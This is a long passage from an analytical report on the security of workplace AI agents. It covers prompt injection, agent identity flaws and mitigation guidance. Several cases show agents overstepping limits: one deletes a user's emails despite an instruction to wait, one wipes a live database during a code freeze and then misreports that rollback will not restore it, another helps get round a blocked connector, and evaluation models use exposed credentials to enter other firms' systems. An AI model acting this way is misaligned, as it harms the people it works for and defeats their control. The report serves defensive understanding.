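A separate identity is safer only if its permissions are narrow. An agent that only checks invoices, for example, does not need to manage the company's email system. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists what administrators can give an agent, including group memberships, administrative roles, and permission to act on behalf of a user. An agent with its own identity may therefore still use someone else's access. Microsoft prevents agents from holding some of the most powerful roles,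 such as Global Administrator, but allows others, such as Exchange Administrator, which manages email for the whole company.

The system that manages agents can also have flaws. The security company Silverfort found that people with the Agent ID Administrator role, which Microsoft created to manage agents' identities, could take over the accounts of other software. They might then have gained control of their employer's entire Microsoft environment. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) says Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. The role now works only on agents' identities.

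This flaw was in Entra, which Agent 365 relies on, not in Agent 365 itself. It came to light before Agent 365's planned release. Exploiting it required an account that already held the role, so an outsider could not have done so just by sending an email. But companies may have assigned the role too freely. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* notes that Microsoft's documentation described the role as privileged, while the administration page did not mark it as such. In Silverfort's review of its customers, just over half already used agent identities, and about half of those had 100 or more. Silverfort's customers may be more advanced than most, but a company with that many can no longer rely on someone remembering what each agent is for.

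### What an employee may lawfully read

Central control helps most with problems that arise when nobody is in charge. The company knows which agent its staff use, can limit it to certain teams, and has records to examine after an incident. Microsoft can also fix a security flaw for every customer at once, as it did with EchoLeak, whereas each OpenClaw user had to update their own copy.

In return, the customer depends on Microsoft to repair flaws in Copilot, and a single flaw exposes thousands of companies at the same time. Between PromptArmor's report in June and the fix in August, a customer that knew about the problem could only have restricted Cowork or turned it off. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, so most customers would not have known to do either.

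Prompt injection remains the hardest risk to control, because permissions do not address it. Suppose a hacker uses a supplier's email account to send the purchasing manager a message with hidden instructions to retrieve confidential contracts. Because she is allowed to read both the message and the contracts, Cowork can open them while preparing a list of suppliers. Every permission check will pass, and the labels on the contracts will not stop it. The checks do not verify whether the request came from her or from the email.

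Having to approve the agent's actions would protect her if it then tried to email the contracts to a stranger, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak or ReLeak, where the data left without any action that needed her approval. Limits on outgoing traffic should stop that kind of theft, but the flaws of 2026 show how hard it is for Microsoft to apply them to every service that handles Copilot's output.

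Employers can at least reduce what an attacker would gain. For routine work with outside email, such as checking invoices, a company could use an agent with its own identity and access to only the invoice mailbox and the list of approved suppliers. The agent would have no access to the manager's contracts or the restructuring plans that HR once shared with everybody. A planted instruction might still make it record a false invoice, so someone would have to check payments before they go out.

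## Leaks and overreach in ordinary use

An agent can leak or delete a company's data without any attacker. It may read more than a task needs, lose track of an instruction, or get around an obstacle in a way its user would not have allowed. Companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes, so most of the known cases come from security firms that sell protection against them or from users who described what went wrong. We can use these cases to understand how the failures happen, but not to estimate how common they are.

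### A password file read ten times

In November 2026, NordLayer, which sells network security products, described two incidents its monitoring tool found. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* names neither affected company, so both accounts rest on NordLayer's word.

In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding agent to review proposed software changes. The project's standing instructions directed the agent to an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code. The token was in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the internal HR system and the login for a business intelligence service. The agent needed only one line of this file, but in each of 10 sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service.

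The agent disclosed the passwords to the model's provider just by opening the file, because the model ran on the provider's servers. The harm depends on what the provider keeps and who can see it. TechRadar reports no misuse of these passwords, but the company would still have to replace them all, because it could not be sure where copies had ended up.

The agent later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It then exposed more passwords by reading all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, often including keys. The agent reported that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. This was good advice, but it helped only if somebody read the session.

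Coding agents generally load a project's standing instructions at the start of every session, and in this project those instructions directed the agent to the password file each time. Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer, says that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next, but that explains little here. The company's own developers had written the instruction that led the agent to the credentials, whereas in Anthropic's phishing exercise an attacker had to supply one.

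The company needed to store the GitLab token separately, so that an agent following the instructions would find only the token, and to limit the token's permissions to what a code review requires. Blocking access to the file would also have kept the token from the agent. Egress control would not have prevented the leak, because an agent must be able to reach its model to work.

### A second key to the same documents

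In the other NordLayer case, an employee wanted an agent to fetch information from Confluence, where the company kept internal documentation. The company's approved MCP connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether an API token, a key that lets a program use a person's account, would work instead, and the agent confirmed that it did.

In this case the employee suggested the workaround and, according to TechRadar, may have done so for convenience. The agent made the workaround easy, whereas someone in IT might have asked why the pages were blocked before helping to open them another way.

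The company had restricted one route to the documents and left another open. Such a token normally carries its owner's permissions, so the agent could presumably read whatever the employee could. To enforce the restriction, administrators would have had to control the tokens in Confluence itself, where the rule would apply to any agent or script requesting the pages. Noreika says that security controls cover only the cases someone foresaw, which is a fair criticism of a rule about one connector, but a rule in Confluence requires less foresight. An approved way to request the pages would also have helped, because an employee in a hurry would have had less reason to look for another way.

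### Screenshots in public

A larger leak also began with a reasonable request. Developers asked coding agents to prove that a visual change to a program worked, and reviewers wanted before-and-after images. GitHub lets people attach images through its website, but agents work from the command line, which offers no way to attach them in a private project. Some agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

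The security company Glow found more than 13,000 of these screenshots and calls the leak PixelLeak. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the screenshots included client information, financial data and recordings of an interface for moving money. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of affected organizations at 343. Glow has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells endpoint security, but public screenshots are easier to verify than anonymous cases.

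One of the organizations was a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees. Its agent published images of a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team missed this because the agent ran on a developer's laptop and uploaded the images to the developer's personal GitHub account. The images were still online when Glow got in touch. In 93% of cases, the images were under a developer's own username.

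At about a third of the affected companies, the workaround came from gitshot, a small tool that developers were using to attach screenshots. In another case, agents saved the workaround as a skill, and many then used it for every development task, which revealed features months before release.

A software company can hardly block GitHub. As in the January theft from Claude Cowork, the data went to the wrong account at an acceptable address. The company could give its agents a login that works only in the company's repositories and cannot make anything public. This fails if the agent can also use the developer's personal login on the same laptop.

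### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent can exceed a limit that its user has stated clearly. Summer Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), which involves making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, she connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

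She had tried the agent for weeks on a less important inbox, where it performed well. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* reports her explanation that the harness dropped her instruction to wait when it shortened the long prompt. The test inbox was smaller and had probably never filled the prompt far enough to cause this, so her testing, though sensible, could not reveal the problem.

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it continued. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended the program. According to the database's headline, the agent "tried to" delete the emails, but in her own post Yue describes it deleting them. All the reports depend on her account.

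Many companies may be unable to stop an agent when something goes wrong. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* cites figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which roughly 58% of organizations said they monitored their agents and only 37% said they could stop one in that situation. The figures are self-reported, and a company that has never tried to stop an agent may overestimate its ability to do so.

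TechTarget also argues that if an expert can lose control of an agent, less technical users should worry. But Yue's expertise made little difference. Her instruction was clear, but it was vulnerable because it existed only as text in the prompt. If the agent had been allowed to read mail but not delete it, that limit would have held however often the harness shortened the prompt, and the agent could still have made its suggestions. A confirmation step in the software, like the one Claude Cowork uses before permanently deleting a file, would also have given her time to refuse.

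In March, China's national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could permanently delete important information by misinterpreting its user, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026). Yue's case was slightly different because, by her account, the agent no longer had the instruction.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a service that writes and hosts software. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. But the agent had access to the application's live database and deleted its contents, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

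Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent and described it on X. The agent told him that returning to an earlier version would not restore the data, but it did. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that still existed, so a company should check its backups itself after an accident like this.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation would have protected Lemkin, because an agent that works on a test copy and has no login for the live database can destroy only the copy, even if it ignores every instruction about a freeze. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

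### Alibaba Cloud's questions for agents

In early December 2026, a developer on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions addressed to his AI agent. He had been using the agent for routine queries about storage, servers, databases and billing. After about an hour, some queries stopped working, and the tool instead returned a block of English text with instructions to report on the computer and the agent itself.

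The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the text, including the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public internet address and the location of the project's code. The list also includes the agent's task, instructions and available tools. None of this was needed to answer a query about storage. In a company, the agent's instructions alone might describe an unannounced product or a customer's problem.

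The developer did not supply the information. He repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text also appeared when he used a different program, as long as the request carried the exact label the official tool uses to identify itself. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, although one other forum user could not reproduce the result.

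Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it was responsible. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, the company said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it wanted details of the environment to recognise attacks more accurately. It said it would use the information only for security, and promised to apply such countermeasures only where it had conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop sending them as prompts.

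Cloud providers need to tell a customer's agent from a criminal's script, but Alibaba Cloud could have blocked the requests and asked the account holder to explain them. Instead, it wrote to the agent, seeking information from a company's computer without asking anyone at the company. Its explanation also doesn't account for the developer getting the same text in response to a single request. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use might have left some trace tied to his set-up, but the evidence is inconclusive. No published evidence shows that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

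Here a legitimate supplier attempted a prompt injection through its official software, so using only trusted sources would not have helped. Such instructions are also effective in error messages, which an agent must read to correct its work.

A sandbox with a short list of approved addresses might have stopped an agent that obeyed the request, but not if the request told it to reply to an Alibaba Cloud address the company had already approved. A VM with no personal details would have protected the login name and email address, but not the agent's task and instructions, which are in the prompt. To protect those, the company would need a control that checks what the agent sends as well as where it sends it.

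Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes an optional setting that labels the tool's requests as coming from an agent, for troubleshooting and statistics. There is no report that the developer had switched it on. A supplier that can identify agents can give them clearer error messages, but it can also give them instructions that the human user may never read.

### Agents from somebody else's laboratory

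On 15 October 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory about agents that the affected companies had not installed. AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organizations during research and evaluation on the internet. According to CERT-In's *Advisories*, the models went beyond what their tasks authorized and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

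The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organizations had left exposed in application configuration, public code repositories and cloud accounts with excessive permissions. They also recovered and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. The advisory rates the threat as critical but calls the underlying weaknesses conventional. A second part covers criminals who deliberately used AI attack tools, which is a different problem.

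None of the affected organizations detected the access. In every disclosed case, the developer found it in an internal review and reported it. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis explains in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) that access through a leaked credential does not set off an alarm.

The companies may have noticed more of these intrusions than it appears, since CERT-In learned of the cases from the developers. An organization might have noticed an intruder and dealt with it without discovering that it was an AI agent. However, NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* notes that Indian organizations must report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, so CERT-In should have heard from some of them if detection were common.

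CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims, and according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*, it did not disclose how many organizations or records were involved. A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which responded to the newspaper before publication. The official said the damage was relatively limited because the developers raised the alarm in time.

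### Why a ban on agents is not enough

One of the victims was an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did backend work for an American company. The agents were doing research with information the American company had supplied, and from there they reached the firm's systems. Banning every agent from the firm's own offices would not have prevented this. In the PixelLeak case, the utility company's billing records likewise became public through the manufacturer's agent.

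A company's ban on agents covers only its own staff, some of whom may use them anyway. Customers, suppliers and AI laboratories may still run agents that hold the company's data or find a way into its systems. The company therefore has to secure the data itself, much as it would against a human intruder. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*, CERT-In advises searching code, its history and configuration files for exposed credentials, replacing any that are found, and shutting down old, unused connections. The agency also recommends multi-factor authentication and keeping logs for at least 180 days. A company can add contract terms on how its suppliers use agents, but these will not bind a laboratory it has never dealt with.

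CERT-In recommends that laboratories block all outgoing network access that a task does not strictly need, and enforce the block in the network instead of in the model's instructions. An agent should also stop automatically if it reaches an outside system or uses unauthorised credentials, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. These limits would have stopped most of the access described in the advisory, even where a company had left its keys publicly accessible.

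### What laboratory incidents reveal about office agents

CERT-In's advisory concerns laboratory evaluations, so it does not measure how often Claude Cowork or Copilot breaks into other companies. Laboratories test models to find out what they can do, sometimes with safeguards switched off and sometimes on tasks that involve hacking. An office product usually runs a released model on ordinary tasks, with approval requests, filters or a sandbox around it. The advisory does not describe the tasks or safeguards in these evaluations, so readers cannot tell which of them would also apply when an agent prepares an employee's expense report.

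The number of evaluation runs is missing too. Five intrusions in a hundred runs would be alarming, while five in ten million might be compatible with a very low rate in normal use. Financial Express similarly notes that the cases do not establish that all agents will exceed their instructions.

The incidents show that a capable model may use a credential it finds, even when its task doesn't authorize it to. An office agent could do the same if it had similar network access and came across a key in a shared folder. A company can test this on its own installation with a fake password, which would be better evidence about its product than an incident in another laboratory. For companies that run their own agents, CERT-In recommends giving each run a short-lived, limited identity, so that a login the agent leaves behind soon stops working.

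## What the cases share and where they differ

Claude Code, Codex, Claude Cowork, OpenClaw and Microsoft 365 Copilot all read text written by strangers and usually act with the access of the employee who uses them. They differ in who can limit that access and who can see how the agent used it. The table omits ClawHub because it supplies skills to agents and is not an agent itself.

| Agent | Who installs it | Whose identity it uses | Untrusted content it reads | What enforces its limits | What administrators can see |
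|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The developer, or the company for its staff | The developer's, including logins stored on the computer | Other people's code, web pages, connector results | Approval by the user or by auto mode's classifier; an optional sandbox around commands | Commands, through endpoint detection; session transcripts on the Enterprise plan |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | The employee, through a personal or company account | The employee's, in each connected application | Email, chat, shared drives, customer records, web pages | A sandbox around Codex's own command tool; auto-review; administrators' rules on plugins and network access | Records of the agent's actions, on company accounts |
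| Claude Cowork | The employee, within limits the company can set | The employee's in connectors; a temporary token in the sandbox | Documents in connected folders, email, web pages, skills | A VM on the laptop or a sandbox on Anthropic's servers; an allowlist | OpenTelemetry records; session transcripts on the Enterprise plan; nothing inside the VM through endpoint detection |
| OpenClaw | The employee, often without approval | The employee's, through stored logins | Chat messages, email, web pages, ClawHub skills | Mostly the user's own settings; the sandbox is off by default | Its commands, if it runs on a company laptop; otherwise perhaps only a login from an unfamiliar address |
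| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Cowork | The employer | The employee's; agents that a company builds can have their own | Outside email, shared documents, web pages, skills | The employee's permissions; Microsoft's filters and sandbox; approval of messages and file changes | An audit log of prompts, responses and files |

How far an attack on one of these agents gets depends mainly on whether something outside the agent enforces the limits.

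Pirch and colleagues explain this with a comparison to operating systems. An operating system treats ordinary programs as untrusted, and its kernel, a separate component with more privileges, checks their requests. Bad input alone does not let a program switch off these checks. In all four OpenClaw-style agents they studied, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who gained control of one could interfere with the other. Cowork's VM is closer to the operating-system model, at least for the code that runs inside it.

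### What each protection costs

The VM that confines Claude Cowork also hides it from endpoint detection, while OpenClaw on a company laptop is easy to monitor but barely confined. A company could get both isolation and monitoring if the agent's maker sent detailed records out of the sandbox. Anthropic offers this through OpenTelemetry, but Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, writes that the default settings leave out prompts and tool names. With those defaults, an administrator could see that an agent was active but not what it was asked to do or which tools it used. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, but a customer can easily check this claim in its own logs.

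Isolation also limits what an agent can do for an employee. According to Borah, Cowork browses with the employee's own copy of Chrome, outside the VM, using the cookies that keep her logged in to websites. This lets the agent fill in a form on a supplier's portal without asking for a password, but an instruction planted on one page could also lead it to act on another site where she is logged in. A separate browser with no logins would be safer, but it could open only public pages.

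Choosing a connector involves a similar compromise. Borah recommends connectors that run on the company's own computers, because administrators can inspect them and keep them on a known version, but in Cowork these connectors run outside the VM.

Automatic checks save employees from approving hundreds of requests, but they can also block an agent from stopping an attack. In August 2026, Willison discussed an attack on Claude Code in which auto mode's classifier allowed a malicious program to start. Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked that command. Willison concluded that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to the user's keys.

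### One document and 5,000 agents

A large company may want to estimate its total risk from the success rate of a single attack. Suppose one malicious document reaches 5,000 agents, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, roughly the rate Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7. The expected number of successes is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 5,000 agents resist is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. The expected number of successes is five whether or not the attempts are independent.

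Benchmarks that repeat attacks can test this assumption. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.1% per attempt would produce at least one success in 100 attempts 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). Anthropic reported 5 to 6%, even though the attacker could adapt after each failure. Rounding could explain this gap, because a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4%. But the results for other Claude models are also lower than independence would predict, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is far too large to come from rounding.

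| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely explanation is that the single-attempt rate averages over very different situations. A model may resist nearly every attack in one situation and few in another. Repeating an attack where the model is strong mostly produces more failed attempts.

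The same applies to 5,000 agents that run on one model with the same instructions. They are close to 5,000 copies of one employee, so a document that fools one may fool many, and a document that one resists may fail everywhere. The outcome can still vary between copies, because models choose their words partly at random and each agent has different material in its prompt. The following three cases all have an average success rate of 0.1%:

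| How the successes are distributed | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Agents that obey when the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 5 | 99.3% | About 5 |
| One document in 100 works, on a tenth of the agents | 5 | 1% | About 500 |
| One document in 1,000 works, on every agent | 5 | 0.1% | 5,000 |

A company might recover from five leaks in an afternoon, while 500 at once could overwhelm its security team. The low chances in the last two cases also understate the risk, because an attacker can send more than one document. In the middle case, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated documents has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

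An experiment by the security company Zscaler suggests that failures cluster by model. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and pay in cryptocurrency, then tested it on a malicious website with each of 26 models. Four of the models made the payment. A company that ran all its agents on one of those four would have had a serious problem, while a company using one of the others might have noticed nothing.

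Using several models should therefore reduce the risk that every agent fails together, but it does not make the agents independent. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, describes a group of flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and three other coding agents. The flaws were unrelated to the agents' models, and different companies had made much the same mistake. Some of the agents automatically processed settings hidden in a downloaded project, so an attacker could run commands without the user's approval.

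One successful attack can also make another more likely. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports on research by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, in which harmful instructions spread between agents through files they load repeatedly. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero, although the warning is itself only text in the prompt.

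Even a correct benchmark rate may be wrong for a particular company. The document may reach 5,000 mailboxes but only 200 agents may open it, so the expected number of successes would be 0.2. The company's agents may also work through a browser or have tools that the benchmark did not include. Opus 4.6 did far worse when it operated a computer through its screen than in a coding test. An agent that obeys the document can do little harm if it cannot access anything valuable.

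Borah makes a related mistake when he says that an attack success rate of about 1% makes a breach a "statistical certainty" across thousands of daily sessions. The rate applies only to sessions that contain an attack, and most sessions probably contain none. To estimate its risk, a company would also need to know how often its agents encounter malicious text, which no benchmark can measure.

### Demonstrations, accidents and crimes

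Researchers demonstrated most of the attacks on these products under controlled conditions. These demonstrations include EchoLeak, ReLeak, the January theft from Claude Cowork and the attack on Copilot Cowork's sandbox. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how productive a single researcher can be. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report every day on flaws in AI tools, and by the middle of the month he had covered ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others.

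A demonstration proves that an attack is possible on the version tested. It provides little evidence of how often attackers try the attack, because the researcher chose the target and could keep working until something succeeded.

The accidents affected real data. Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, Replit's agent deleted a live database, and coding agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots. The intrusions in the CERT-In advisory also happened without criminal intent, but the victims had not installed the agents. None of these cases required an attacker to manipulate a model, and a vague instruction and too much access were enough to cause some of them.

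Criminals carried out ClawHavoc, and their skills mostly relied on persuading a person or an agent to install ordinary malware. The Cline intrusion was closer to an attack through an agent, because Cline traced the weakness to an agent that anyone could instruct by filing a problem report.

### Prompt injection by criminals

There is good evidence that criminals are attempting prompt injection and could easily buy tools for it, but little evidence of successful thefts. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published findings from the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a collection that grows by 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Some of the planted instructions were pranks or harmless requests, while others were attempts to steal keys or delete files. The number classed as malicious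 rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Forcepoint found ten prompt injections on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that tried to make an agent with access to a payment account send $5,000. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that attackers were sharing tools. Google searched only static websites, such as blogs and forums, so it could not count attacks that arrive by email, which matter more for an office agent.

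By July, criminals were advertising tools designed for the purpose. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, starting at about $150 a month, to tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them, so an agent asked to summarise the week could read one that the employee had never opened. A sample PDF passed a VirusTotal scan because it contained only text and no malware.

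Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental and suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted in November that Proofpoint had not established that the attacks were in wide use.

The payment websites Zscaler tested were already online. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but no payment matched the small amount requested on the site, so the payments are not evidence that the site had fooled an agent.

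Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a 67% rise in mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. That figure combines three topics, and criminals also discuss agents as tools for their own work, so it does not mean that prompt injection attacks grew by two-thirds.

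The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a Russia-aligned group used prompt injection in a real operation in September. The group put the text inside a malicious script to disrupt the AI tools that defenders use to analyse code, rather than to attack an office agent.

A phishing campaign described by the security company Barracuda on 7 October is more relevant to office workers. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the employee and hidden instructions for the employee's AI assistant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The hidden text could lead the assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent. This attack works even if the assistant can only write summaries, because the employee opens the attachment. Barracuda did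 not say how widespread the campaign was or whether it had succeeded.

Companies may have missed some successful attacks, because a planted instruction can look like an authorised request in the log. Still, security vendors have a strong commercial reason to publicise a large theft of this kind. Their reports through early November describe attempts, tools and tests, which suggests that successful attacks were still uncommon or too small to attract attention.

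### What official guidance recommends

On 8 December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because a model does not separate instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that attackers may always be able to trick it into misusing its authority. He therefore advises companies to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and to avoid using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

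David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent would lose access to the company's files while reading a stranger's email. None of the five products in the comparison generally works this way, and the rule would make them less useful for answering outside email. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may give a warning.

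The same month, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In January, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) used the framework, in its own wording, to assess OpenClaw and found problems under all ten headings, including prompt injection, poisoned memory, excessive autonomy and missing human approval. That result is slightly exaggerated, because the only problem it found under communication between agents was what future versions might do. Its broader conclusion, that OpenClaw was not designed for companies, is consistent with the project's advice about sharing it.

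The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. It asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and announced an initiative on agent standards in February.

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced more detailed joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends that companies add agents to their existing security programme, including NIST's "zero trust" approach, under which companies do not trust a program just because it is inside their network. It also recommends that companies introduce agents gradually, give them more access only after they have performed well, and keep a way to reverse their actions.

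The agencies also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. This conflicts with how vendors sell the products. OpenAI describes its finance team using ChatGPT Work for the month-end accounts, and Anthropic suggests giving Cowork a folder of contracts. Anthropic stresses what companies lose by not using agents, while the agencies put more weight on the worst case. The agencies are writing for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as for businesses. They even suggest checking whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped before automating it.

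A small business that followed this advice strictly could hardly give an agent access to its email. The advice makes more sense as a starting point for companies that do not yet know what their agents can access.

### Which incidents the recommendations would have prevented

| Recommendation | An incident it would have prevented | An incident it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the access a task needs | The deletion of Replit's live database | EchoLeak, which used access the employee needed for her job |
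| Egress control | The upload in Anthropic's phishing exercise | The January theft from Claude Cowork, which used an approved address |
| Approval for serious actions | The deletion of Summer Yue's emails, if the software had enforced it | ReLeak, which needed no action that required approval |
| An inventory of agents | None by itself | The intrusions in India, by agents the victims did not run |
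| Separate identities | Many of the PixelLeak uploads, if agents could not use personal logins | EchoLeak, if the separate identity had the same broad access |

Least privilege would have helped in the widest range of cases. Yue's agent needed only to read her mail, and the coding agent that opened a password file ten times needed only one token from it. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent meant only to install patches also deletes firewall logs when a user asks it to, because it has permission to write anywhere and nobody checks whether the user may give such an order. In the EchoLeak case, removing unnecessary access would have left less to steal, though it would not have stopped the email from influencing Copilot. David C's rule could have stopped the theft by separating the stranger's email from the internal documents.

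Egress control would have stopped the weather skill on ClawHub from sending OpenClaw's keys to an unknown address. It works less well when the data leaves through a service the company needs, such as GitHub in the PixelLeak case or Microsoft's own services in most of the ReLeak attacks.

Approval works best for rare actions that an employee understands, such as permanently deleting files or changing a supplier's bank details. It would not have prevented the phishing exercise, because the employee had already asked Claude Code to run the instructions. The agencies suggest that several agents could approve moderately risky actions, with a person also approving the most serious ones. Approval by several agents is a weaker check than it sounds if they all run on the same model.

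An inventory would have revealed the unapproved OpenClaw installations that Token Security found at its customers and the copies that the altered Cline package installed, but somebody would still have had to remove them. The agencies therefore recommend a registry that also controls access, so that company systems block any unlisted agent or key. This would stop an unknown agent with its own key, but it might not stop the sales manager's OpenClaw, because it logs in as the sales manager.

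Giving each agent its own identity prevents little unless the company also limits the agent's permissions. The joint guidance describes a purchasing agent with its own identity and broad access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, which appear in the log as normal activity by a trusted agent.

None of the five recommendations deals directly with ClawHavoc, because many of its victims may have installed the malware by hand. The agencies' advice to allow only approved tools and versions would have helped if the company applied it to what employees install as well as what agents use, and checked who published each tool. Bitsight found criminals discussing a campaign of about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as AI skills or MCP servers, including one whose name suggested it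 came from Docker.
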